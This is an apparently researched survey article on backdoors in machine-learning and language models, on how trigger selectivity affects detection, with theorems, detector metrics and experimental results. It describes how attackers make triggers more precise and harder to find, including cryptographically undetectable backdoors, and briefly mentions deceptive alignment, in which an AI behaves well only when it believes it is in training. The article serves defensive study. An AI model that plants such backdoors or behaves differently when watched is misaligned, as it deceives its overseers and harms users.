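# Does making a backdoor more selective make it easier or harder to detect?

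## Backdoors, selectivity and how detection is scored

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input meets a condition known to whoever planted it. The condition is called the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called the payload. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless a request contains a particular phrase (the trigger), in which case it inserts a security hole (the payload). Anthropic has trained research models of roughly this kind, known as sleeper agents.

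Microsoft, which has developed a backdoor scanner for language models, distinguishes backdoors from malware in a model's files. Malware is hostile code that runs when someone loads the model, and standard scanners look for it. A backdoor is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no suspicious code for those scanners to find.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests the wrong city. A fraction of the training examples instead begin with "Quartz ledger:" and have a target answer that agrees with the user. The finished model corrects a user who suggests Quito, unless the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees. Two numbers describe such a model. The attack success rate is the share of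 triggered inputs on which the payload (here, agreeing with the user) appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. In this example it stays at about 0.88, the same as before, so it does not reveal the backdoor.

Three kinds of attacker can plant a backdoor. The first slips examples into data that others will train on. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that this threatens even a company that trains its own models, because nobody can check everything in a dataset that comes partly from the web. (TrojAI was a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, which it calls trojans.) The second controls training, as a contractor might, and can choose the data and settings and test the result before handing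 it over. The third alters a released model and uploads it again under a similar name. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) lists three ways to alter the model: further training on poisoned data, tampering with the reward signal in reinforcement learning, and editing the weights directly.

A buyer's usual checks do little to reveal a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, backdoored a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that fine-tunes a model without changing the original ones. The adapter classified prompts as attacks or harmless requests. When the trigger was placed before the prompt, it labeled every attack in the test as harmless. Without the trigger, it scored 94.8%, compared with 95.7% for an adapter with no poisoned training data, a difference of one example in a test of 116.

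*ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that attackers trigger themselves from backdoors that unsuspecting users trigger by typing common words, for instance so that the attacker can feed them propaganda. An attacker who relies on users wants a trigger that comes up often.

Almost everything known about detecting backdoors comes from ones that researchers planted themselves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a few documented cases of real-world poisoning (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service), but by its description, none involved a hidden trigger.

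### Four things "selective" can mean

Papers call a backdoor precise, specific or stealthy for several different reasons, and the reasons come apart.

A backdoor may be selective simply because its trigger is rare. Trigger rarity is how seldom the trigger occurs in ordinary use, and it depends more on the text people write than on the model. The TrojAI test team faced a trade-off between rarity and naturalness when choosing trigger phrases. Strings of random words hardly ever came up by accident but looked odd to anyone reading the input, while common idioms looked natural but also appeared in innocent text.

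A backdoor is selective in the strict sense if it stays inactive when its trigger is absent, including on near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger without meeting its condition. A rare trigger does not guarantee this. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes copies of Qwen3-8B that were each poisoned with a different candidate trigger. Short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" are rare in the text that stood in for pretraining data, yet models with those triggers produced the payload on 28–29% of inputs that did not contain them, close to the paper's unconditional baseline of 32%. Models with longer, structured triggers cleanly separated inputs that contained the trigger from inputs that did not, even though some parts of those triggers were more common.

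Some backdoors fire only for certain kinds of input. In TrojAI's image models, a coloured patch might change the label of one class of traffic sign and leave every other class alone. Other models responded only to a patch in a certain place, or only to a red one. To train this behaviour, the test team often put the patch on classes it was not meant to affect and kept the correct labels. Such training examples, which resemble the trigger but are paired with normal behaviour, are called negative examples. The trigger in these models can equally be described as a combination (this patch on this class), which makes the patch on any other class a near miss. The choice of description is partly a matter of terminology, but it determines which inputs count as misfires.

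Finally, the payload may be narrow, such as one fixed sentence rather than an open-ended tendency to write insecure code. This seems to make the backdoor easier to detect. Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and has more trouble reconstructing triggers whose payload varies.

### Misfires depend on where one looks

The standard measure of selectivity starts from misfires. Take a set of inputs $D$, none of which meets the trigger condition. The collateral activation rate is

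$$c(D) = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } D \text{ on which the payload appears}}{\text{number of inputs in } D}$$

and selectivity on $D$ is $1 - c(D)$. Papers also call $c(D)$ the false trigger rate or the misfire rate. They often quote it as if it were a property of the model. It is a property of the model and $D$ together, and the choice of $D$ can move it from almost nothing to almost everything.

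Lelle's adapter shows this well. Its trigger was a citation of one numbered section in one RFC (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards). Lelle then put other prefixes in front of the same attack prompts and counted how often the adapter called them harmless:

| Prefix | Collateral activation rate |
| --- | --- |
| A different RFC, with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
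| Another technical authority (ISO, OWASP and similar), with a section number | 17% |
| Legal and regulatory citations | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The adapter's selectivity is 0.97 when tested with random phrases but 0.04 when tested with other RFCs, because it had learned to respond to something close to "RFC plus a number".

Most of the low misfire rates in the literature come from ordinary prompts. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that backdoors with one-word triggers misfired on 0.8–1.2% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, and those with triggers of four or five words on 0.1%. In *MEGen* (2024), which inserted the backdoor by editing the weights directly, the payload appeared on at most 1.4% of clean inputs across five datasets. These rates matter because they are what a normal user would encounter. They are weak evidence of how often a backdoor misfires on near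 misses, since a general pool of queries will contain few of them.

The collateral activation rate can vary widely even among near misses. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built triggers from two words, one in the instruction and one in the text to be processed. The payload was meant to appear only when both words were present. In an emotion-sorting task, the payload was the label "joy". One of their models, LLaMA-30B with a poison fraction of 1% (the share of training examples that teach the backdoor), misfired on 0.55% of inputs that had only the instruction word and on 39% of inputs that had only the other. The same model without any poison gave the label "joy" on nearly 2% of both sets, since a clean classifier sometimes gives that label by mistake. A collateral activation rate of a percent or two can therefore be ordinary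 error, and it means little without the clean model's rate for comparison.

Selectivity can also arise by luck. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) studied face-recognition models whose triggers were objects that people wear. A bandana trigger often misfired, with more than half of 26 other accessories setting it off over 50% of the time. A sunglasses trigger seemed precise, because only one new pair of sunglasses caused any misfires. But three people in the clean training data wore eyeglasses and had served as unplanned negative examples. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 test pairs set off the backdoor every time.

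### What the defender has, and what the defender wants

The weakest defender sees only outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes someone who has downloaded a model from a public site and can do nothing but prompt it. (Such a person does have the weights on disk, so the limit is really one of tools and skill. For a model behind a commercial interface it is a hard limit.)

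A defender who can inspect the weights has more options, especially with a clean reference model. Subtracting the reference's weights from the suspect's gives the weight difference, which isolates what fine-tuning changed. Khilar's auditor has the suspect's weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base, and never runs the suspect. The TrojAI team trained its models from scratch where it could, partly because fine-tuning them all from one source would have made detection much easier. However, cryptographers have proved that some specially constructed backdoors escape every efficient inspection of the weights.

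A defender who can run the model and inspect its internals can read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The training data would be more useful for some purposes, and NIST describes a family of defences that search it for poisoned examples. But in a 2026 post on defending against data poisoning, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender should not count on having the training data, because an attacker would delete the evidence and an outside auditor would never have seen the data.

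Detection depends on what the defender knows as well as what they have. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), earlier detectors often needed labelled examples of the backdoor at work, knowledge of the attacker's task, or the means to train a new model. Hughes and colleagues think the defender has to know the payload. Models have many harmless conditional behaviours (a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish), so a search for any hidden condition would produce too many false alarms. Microsoft, by contrast, designed its scanner to need no knowledge of the payload, though it works best on the fixed payloads mentioned above.

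"Detection" covers three tasks. One is flagging a model, which means deciding before deployment whether it has a backdoor. The main difficulty is that models that perform badly look like backdoored ones. TrojAI had problems with false positives throughout, and many of them were ordinary misclassifications.

Another approach is to flag suspicious inputs while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters. It runs a set of clean prompts to learn the normal range of activation spikes at each point where the adapter attaches to the model, keeps the points that vary least, and scores each new prompt by its average number of standard deviations from normal. *SpecGuard* (2026) instead compares the model with a second "draft" model that tries to predict its output, and treats strong disagreement as a warning. It can miss triggered inputs that fail to set off the payload, because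 these look normal, though with near-perfect attacks only 0.0–0.3% of triggered queries fell within the clean range. It can also wrongly flag some clean queries, mostly those with short answers, because the two models disagree on them even without a trigger.

The last task is to recover the trigger, and standards for success differ a good deal. Khilar counts a success only if the top-ranked candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that any input that activates the backdoor should count, which makes the task easier. Recovering a trigger can be much harder than flagging a backdoored model. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their backdoored models but hard to find the trigger consistently, because many unrelated tokens also broke the models' safeguards.

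### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each model or input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold the user picks. Recall is the share of backdoored cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random backdoored case scores above a random clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and later switched to AUC. Under cross-entropy, teams had spent much of their effort adjusting their detectors' confidence, while the program cared about whether the detectors could tell backdoored models from clean ones.

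AUC can also mislead, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while users run a detector at only one. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 clean adapters, and real backdoors are presumably far rarer than that. For this reason, many papers also report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

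One of Lelle's detectors tries a set of prefixes on a suspect adapter and measures how often each one makes an attack prompt pass as harmless. The adapter's score is the gap between the rate for the most effective prefix and the average rate. Lelle tested the detector on 30 poisoned and four clean adapters. When none of the prefixes contained an RFC citation, the AUC was 0.908, meaning that the poisoned adapter scored higher in about 109 of the 120 possible poisoned–clean pairs. At the lowest threshold that flagged none of the clean adapters, the detector caught 25 of the 30 poisoned ones. The five it missed were trained on few poisoned examples, and their backdoors worked only part of the time.

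"Zero false positives" is a weak claim when only four clean adapters were tested, as Lelle acknowledges. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, finding no false positives in four adapters would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true false-positive rate of about 50%. The evidence is weaker than that because the threshold was derived from the same four adapters.

### Two opposed intuitions

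One intuition is that a more selective backdoor is harder to detect because it misfires less often. The 2020 study of physical triggers notes that misfires could make a model's owner suspicious, perhaps even before release, and lead to a search for the backdoor. If the collateral activation rate on ordinary prompts is $c$, a tester who tries $n$ of them sees at least one misfire with probability $1 - (1 - c)^n$. For 100 prompts, that probability is 63% at $c = 1\%$ and about 10% at $c = 0.1\%$. The tester must also recognise the payload.

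Near misses that activate a backdoor also give a deliberate search more ways to find it. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. Lelle's detector reached an AUC of 1.000 without trying the true trigger, as long as the inputs it did try included other RFC citations. Those citations would not have helped if the backdoor had ignored them.

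The contrary intuition is that a model needs extra machinery to tell the trigger from its near misses, and that this machinery may leave a trace. In Khilar's version, if a model has learned to detect one token, the weights that read its input must have changed by an unusually large amount for that token and not for others. There is some evidence that learning to exclude near misses makes the attack less effective. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, adding negative examples with lengths close to the trigger's reduced misfires at those lengths but also lowered the peak attack success rate. This does not show that the backdoor leaves a trace a defender can find, and Hughes and colleagues expect a good backdoor to leave none unless its trigger is present.

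Both intuitions could be right, because the first is mostly about defenders who observe a model's behavior and the second is mostly about defenders who examine its internals.

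## What the theorems say about rare and precise triggers

Theorists have studied backdoor detection as a game with fixed rules, so they can prove who wins. Whether a rarer, more precise backdoor helps the attacker depends mostly on whether the defender ever has a triggered input.

### Flagging a triggered input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a defender who does have one. Its game uses functions that label each input 0 or 1, as a spam filter labels messages.

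1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution $D$ of inputs (the mail the filter will see) and a clean function $f$ from some class $F$, such as all networks of a given design.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$, also from $F$. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, and it may disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
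4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger. The defender can inspect the function completely and must say which pair it is.

So the defender must flag a triggered input as it arrives, but never has to search for the trigger. The defender can't recognize a triggered input from the input alone, because the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs.

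A defender who guesses is right half the time. For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence (the probability of being right against the strongest attacker) is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(F)$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is: the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in $F$ can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "spam if the score exceeds $t$" have VC dimension 1. They can give any single message either label, but they can never flag the lower-scoring of two messages and pass the higher-scoring one.

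Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, the backdoor changes at most one answer in 100,000. The product of $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension is then 0.01, and the defender is right 99% of the time, ignoring the constant. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the product is 1 and the defender can only guess. With the constants from the proof, the defender's best confidence is between 0.85 and 0.995 for the smaller $\varepsilon$ and within 0.001 of one half for the larger.

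A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender in the proof because it lets the defender take more samples without hitting inputs whose answers the attacker changed. The defender samples inputs from $D$, records the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict how a normal member of the class would answer the input being checked. If the suspect function answers differently, the defender flags the input. This goes wrong if the samples include changed answers. At $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the defender can take 20,000 samples and still have an 80% chance of avoiding all changed answers, and that is enough samples to predict a class of VC dimension 1,000 with an error rate of at most 5%. The defender corrects for unlucky draws by repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the same 80% chance allows only 200 samples, which is far too few for such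 a flexible class.

$\varepsilon$ mixes selectivity with trigger rarity. If the trigger occurs in a share $p$ of inputs, the attack success rate is $a$ and the collateral activation rate is $c$, then

$$\varepsilon \approx pa + (1-p)c$$

as long as the payload always changes the answer. For a very rare trigger, $\varepsilon$ is therefore about equal to the collateral activation rate on $D$. A backdoor that misfires on 0.1% of general queries, like the ones with four- or five-word triggers in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, has an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 0.001 however rare the phrase is. Near misses count only as often as they turn up in $D$. Lelle's adapter, which responded to almost any RFC citation, could have a tiny $\varepsilon$ on traffic that seldom mentions RFCs.

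The guarantee is weak for large models. VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and for a class with a VC dimension of one billion, the guarantee is better than guessing only when $\varepsilon$ is below about one in 30 billion. The theorem covers the worst case over all functions and distributions, so real models may well be easier to defend, but it doesn't prove that they are.

The result also requires the trigger to be chosen at random after the attacker has committed to $f$. Otherwise, the attacker could start from a function that already treats $x^*$ as a special case and present a function with a different special case as the "backdoored" one. The defender would then have no way to tell which was which, even in a class with VC dimension 1. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the guarantee covers only attack methods that would work for most triggers. Christiano and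 colleagues acknowledge that the trigger would also not be random in deceptive alignment, the application that motivated their work, in which an AI system behaves well only when it sees signs that it is in training.

### When computing time is limited

The defender in that proof may need exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, the usual formal meaning of "efficient".

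If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random labelled examples, an efficient defender also exists, because the learning algorithm can replace the slow prediction step. The converse is false, because one can construct an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

No efficient defender can protect general programs, modeled as polynomial-size circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. The backdoored circuit in the proof differs from the clean one on exactly one input out of $2^n$, where $n$ is the input's length in bits. The VC formula implies that a defender with unlimited time would catch this backdoor almost every time,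 but an efficient defender does essentially no better than random guessing, even when given the trigger. So a more precise backdoor is easier for this kind of defender to detect only if the defender has enough computing power to exploit the precision.

For decision trees, the defender can check an input in about the time it takes to evaluate the tree once. A decision tree checks one input variable after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random bits, a leaf that the tree reaches after checking $k$ different variables covers a share $2^{-k}$ of them. A backdoor can single out a rare input only if the clean tree or the backdoored one checks many variables on it. A clean tree with few leaves seldom does this on a random input, so the defender counts the checks. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a target confidence of 99%, the rule flags any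 input that needs 17 or more checks, and the proof covers every backdoor with $\varepsilon$ below one in ten billion.

This is a proven case of the intuition that a precise trigger needs extra machinery and that the machinery is detectable. The result doesn't extend easily to other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a Boolean formula that differs from a simple one on a single input. Yet on random inputs, each of its gates receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so a defender looking for gates in unusual states would find none. An equivalent formula does have a part that is active almost only on the trigger, so they suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

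### Flagging a poisoned model

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a defender who has a model's trained weights and some clean data but no triggered input. The attacker may have replaced a fraction $\gamma$ of the $N$ training examples with examples from another distribution, and the defender has to say whether this happened. If clean examples follow the distribution $P_0$ and poisoned ones follow $P_b$, the probability of error is at least

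$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

Here $\gamma N$ is the expected poison count, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound holds even for a defender who has the training set and knows both distributions, so it also holds for a defender who has only the weights.

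With 100 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.001, the defender errs at least 45% of the time. With ten poisoned examples at the same distance, that minimum rises to 49.5%, so changing the training data less helps the attacker avoid detection.

However, the bound gives no guarantee once $\gamma N \times \mathrm{TV}$ reaches 1, and most backdoors in the experimental literature are probably well past that point. In Khilar's example, clean data would practically never contain "Quartz ledger:" followed by agreement with a wrong answer, so the distance is close to 1. The bound then rules nothing out, even if the attacker expects to slip in only one such example. Detection from the weights may still be hard, but this theorem doesn't forbid it. The theorem protects only attackers whose poisoned examples could pass for clean ones, target answers included. Making a backdoor more selective probably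 weakens that protection, because negative examples add to the number of altered examples and may contain odd phrases of their own.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector can work against every possible backdoor unless the number of possible training examples is very small. The number of training examples required, $N$, grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible ones. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, their formula gives an $N$ of more than $10^{900}$, even if clean and poisoned data overlap only slightly. The result means that every detector has some backdoor that defeats it, which doesn't imply that any single backdoor defeats them all. They conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker, explicitly or implicitly. They also complain that almost all published defences were evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive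 rate for clean ones.

Both theorems can hold because they assume defenders with different information. Suppose a backdoor changes one answer in a billion. A defender who has only the model would have to find that one input, or some trace that the backdoor's training left. A defender who also has the input can compare the model's answer with the answer predicted by the rest of its behaviour. This comparison is more reliable when such deviations are rarer. The small quantities in the theorems also differ, since $\varepsilon$ describes how the finished function behaves and $\gamma N \times \mathrm{TV}$ describes its training data. A few distinctive training examples could in principle produce a backdoor that changes many answers, and a large number of them could produce one that changes very few.

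Khilar cites three results, including these two, as agreeing that detectability scales with how often the behaviour deviates. These two agree that deviation matters but differ on the direction of its effect. More deviation hurts the defender in the game with a triggered input, while more poisoned data can only weaken the limit on a defender who has no triggered input.

### The price in clean accuracy

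The third result Khilar cites concerns what a backdoor costs the attacker. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, model the trigger as a fixed change to the input, like a patch on an image, that should make a classifier give one target label. Some triggered inputs may land in a region where clean inputs with the other label are common. The model cannot give both answers there, so it has to be wrong on one group or the other. Wang and colleagues show that the poisoned model's prediction error on clean data is at least

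$$C_1\,(\rho\, g)^{\beta} - (\text{a term that usually shrinks as the training set grows})$$

where $\rho$ is the poison fraction, $g$ is the lowest density of such clean inputs in a small region around the place to which the trigger moves them, $C_1$ is a positive constant, and $\beta$ is at least 1 and depends on how one measures error.

The attacker therefore loses the least accuracy when the trigger lands where clean data are sparse. If clean data follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger has to move inputs some minimum distance, which increases slowly with the size of the training set. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small change in that direction is enough. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why invisible triggers work on images, where many combinations of pixel values never occur naturally. In their test on CIFAR-10, a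 standard set of small images, a more conspicuous patch raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93 on clean images and from 0.87 to 0.99 on triggered ones.

This favours rare triggers. *ConfGuard* describes attackers who want unsuspecting users to set off the backdoor with common words. Such an attacker has to accept some loss of clean accuracy or a backdoor that often fails, and a defender may be able to notice either. Khilar adds that this tradeoff applies to the common-token triggers that are hardest to read from the weights. But the bound shrinks to zero as the poison fraction does, and Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack succeeds in that limit. For a large training set with a few hundred poisoned examples, the guaranteed loss may be too small to measure.

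### Triggers that work like signatures

The most precise triggers are ones that nobody can produce without a secret key, such as digital signatures. The key holder can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature. A signature with one wrong character is as invalid as random text, so a defender can't find inputs that partly activate the backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an attacker who supplies a classifier can backdoor it, whatever the model, so that a slight change turns any input into a triggered one. An efficient defender who can query both the clean and the backdoored versions cannot find any input on which they differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help the defender make new ones. The collateral activation rate is therefore practically zero on every set of inputs that such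 a defender could assemble.

That theorem assumes a defender who cannot look inside the model. For defenders who can, Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for two simple kinds of network. Random Fourier feature models apply fixed random waves to the input and train only what comes after. The other kind has a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative values. In both cases, no efficient defender can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The Fourier result assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows from the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The ReLU result assumes that detecting a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data is hard.

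Christiano and colleagues gave their defender an input to judge because of these theorems. A defender cannot reliably flag a backdoored model that is indistinguishable from a clean one.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the Fourier result: someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the backdoor does, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage. Their own theorem guarantees the owner an advantage over people without the key, and it covers deep networks. The backdoor is also hidden from defenders with unlimited computing time, because the backdoored and clean networks have almost the same probability distribution over all their weights. How close the distributions are depends on how strongly the first layer compresses its input. If the layer turns every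 10,000 numbers into one, the total variation distance is about 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a defender could beat a coin toss by only about half a percentage point.

The theorem requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences by more than a bounded factor, and inputs must be whole numbers within a bounded range. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a different one to which the network responds almost identically, which is a narrower power than choosing the payload freely. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find any pair with responses that close. Clean networks of this type contain such pairs too, and the backdoor gives its owner a way to find them, which helps explain how it can be invisible.

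None of these white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation and is far from practical, and even its clean models must contain obfuscated programs. Other researchers have compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They claim that a defender with the weights cannot find a trigger, which is a weaker claim than that the defender cannot tell anything is wrong.

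### Backdoors that training can install

All of these cryptographic backdoors need an attacker who can set the weights or tamper with the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get the same protection.

Suppose a training procedure takes $m$ examples, each labelled as triggered or not by its paired response, and yields a model that produces the payload on new inputs that meet the trigger condition and not on others. The procedure has then learned the condition from $m$ examples, so a defender who also has $m$ labelled examples can run it and obtain an equally accurate copy of the condition. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a condition from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. Keeping a key secret makes no difference, because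 the key can influence the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret conditions on sequences of 16 numbers. One condition depended on whether the number at a single secret position was large. The other depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is very hard for ordinary training to learn. The attacker trained models to show a payload when the condition held, and the defender trained the same base models to recognise the condition. With 10,000 triggered examples, and 0.5 as the score for guessing, the results were:

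| Secret condition | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models still scored 0.82–0.87 on their own training examples. The models had memorised many of these examples without learning a rule.

A second experiment bears more directly on selectivity. The trigger required all of $k$ strings to appear in the input, with $k$ from 1 to 10, and the negative examples included inputs that contained only some of them. A larger $k$ makes the condition harder to meet and adds more kinds of near miss. Both sides needed more examples as $k$ grew, and at every $k$ they needed about the same number. Their typical requirements were equal or one step apart on a grid from 30 to 10,000 examples.

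In these tests the defender received correct labels. In other runs, the defender had to find likely triggers with an existing trigger-inversion tool and label them by the model's behaviour. The defender then needed no extra examples for one or two strings, and about one grid step more for three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. A more demanding trigger thus made good examples harder to collect, but learning from them stayed about as easy for the defender as for the attacker.

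The theorem's main limit is that it assumes the defender already has representative triggered inputs, which are hard to get when the trigger is rare and selective. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests finding them through red-teaming and investigating past incidents. The theorem also concerns how to reconstruct the trigger condition, not how to detect that a model has a backdoor. It does show that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot install a signature-like trigger that works reliably on new inputs, so a perfectly unforgeable trigger requires deeper access to the model or its training.

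### The lattice results of late 2026

The Fourier result and the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues both rely on forms of learning with errors (LWE), the lattice problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations that contain small random errors. Both use unstructured LWE, while cryptographic standards often use structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, whose algebraic regularity makes them faster.

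In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a quantum algorithm for some structured problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that if the result is correct, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm appears too slow to use. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. Some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured systems.

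Another line of attack needs no quantum computer and builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) worked with ChatGPT to derive an attack on structured learning with errors (LWE) whose running time is about $2^{O(s/\sqrt{\log s})}$ instead of $2^{O(s)}$, where $s$ measures the size of the problem. The derivation extends to dense LWE, which lacks the special structure, so it comes near the assumptions behind the backdoor theorems. The gain is slight, though, dividing the exponent by four at $s = 65{,}536$, ignoring constants, and Smart does not present the attack as practical.

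The undetectability theorems assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying problem, and none of these attacks runs in polynomial time. At most, an attacker who relied on lattices might need larger networks for the same protection. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor doesn't depend on lattices, since it can be built from any one-way function.

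## How precisely trained backdoors fire

In the theorems, the attacker chooses how many inputs the backdoor affects. Real attackers have to train the backdoor into the model, and it often fires on many more inputs than they intended.

### Early evidence from film reviews and sunglasses

Until about 2021, researchers who backdoored text classifiers mostly reported clean accuracy and attack success rate. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, showed that a backdoor can score well on both and still go off far too easily. They trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The trigger was the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", and the payload was a label of the attacker's choice. They then inserted the trigger, or a shorter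 version of it, into reviews that should have received the other label:

| Inserted sentence | Payload label, backdoored model | Same label, clean model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full trigger | 96% | 6% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94% | 7% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 93% | 7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 40% | 6% |

People often write sentences like these in film reviews, so ordinary users would trigger the backdoor by accident. Clean accuracy did not reveal this (93.4%, against 93.5% for the clean model), presumably because few test reviews contained such a sentence.

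Yang and colleagues proposed the false triggered rate, which is the collateral activation rate on a particular set of near misses. The tester inserts several parts of the trigger, one at a time, into clean texts and averages the results. Across three sets of reviews and two sets of toxic or harmless comments, sentence triggers had false triggered rates of 55–99%. Training with negative examples that contained some but not all of the trigger words lowered the rates to 4–10%, and the attack success rate stayed above 95%.

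The negative examples may not explain all of the added selectivity, because Yang and colleagues also changed which weights they trained. The more selective backdoor was also less durable in one test. After being trained on Yelp reviews and then on clean film reviews, it worked only 40% of the time, while the ordinary sentence backdoor still worked 96% of the time. In two other such tests, the selective backdoor lost almost none of its effectiveness.

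The sunglasses backdoor in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* had shown the same effect by accident, because its precision depended on three people in the clean data who wore eyeglasses. Without those three, the average misfire rate for 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves and masks, also rose, from 20% to over 50%. Removing them also left the model with seven faces to tell apart instead of ten, so the comparison isn't perfect. The researchers then deliberately added negative examples for the bandana backdoor, using correctly labelled photos of people in five other bandanas. This greatly reduced misfires but did not eliminate them.

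### Longer triggers and similar phrases

More recent measurements on language models look better for the attacker, at least on ordinary prompts. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested triggers of one to five words in three models that can use tools. The ranges below cover all three models, and the success rates also cover three subject areas:

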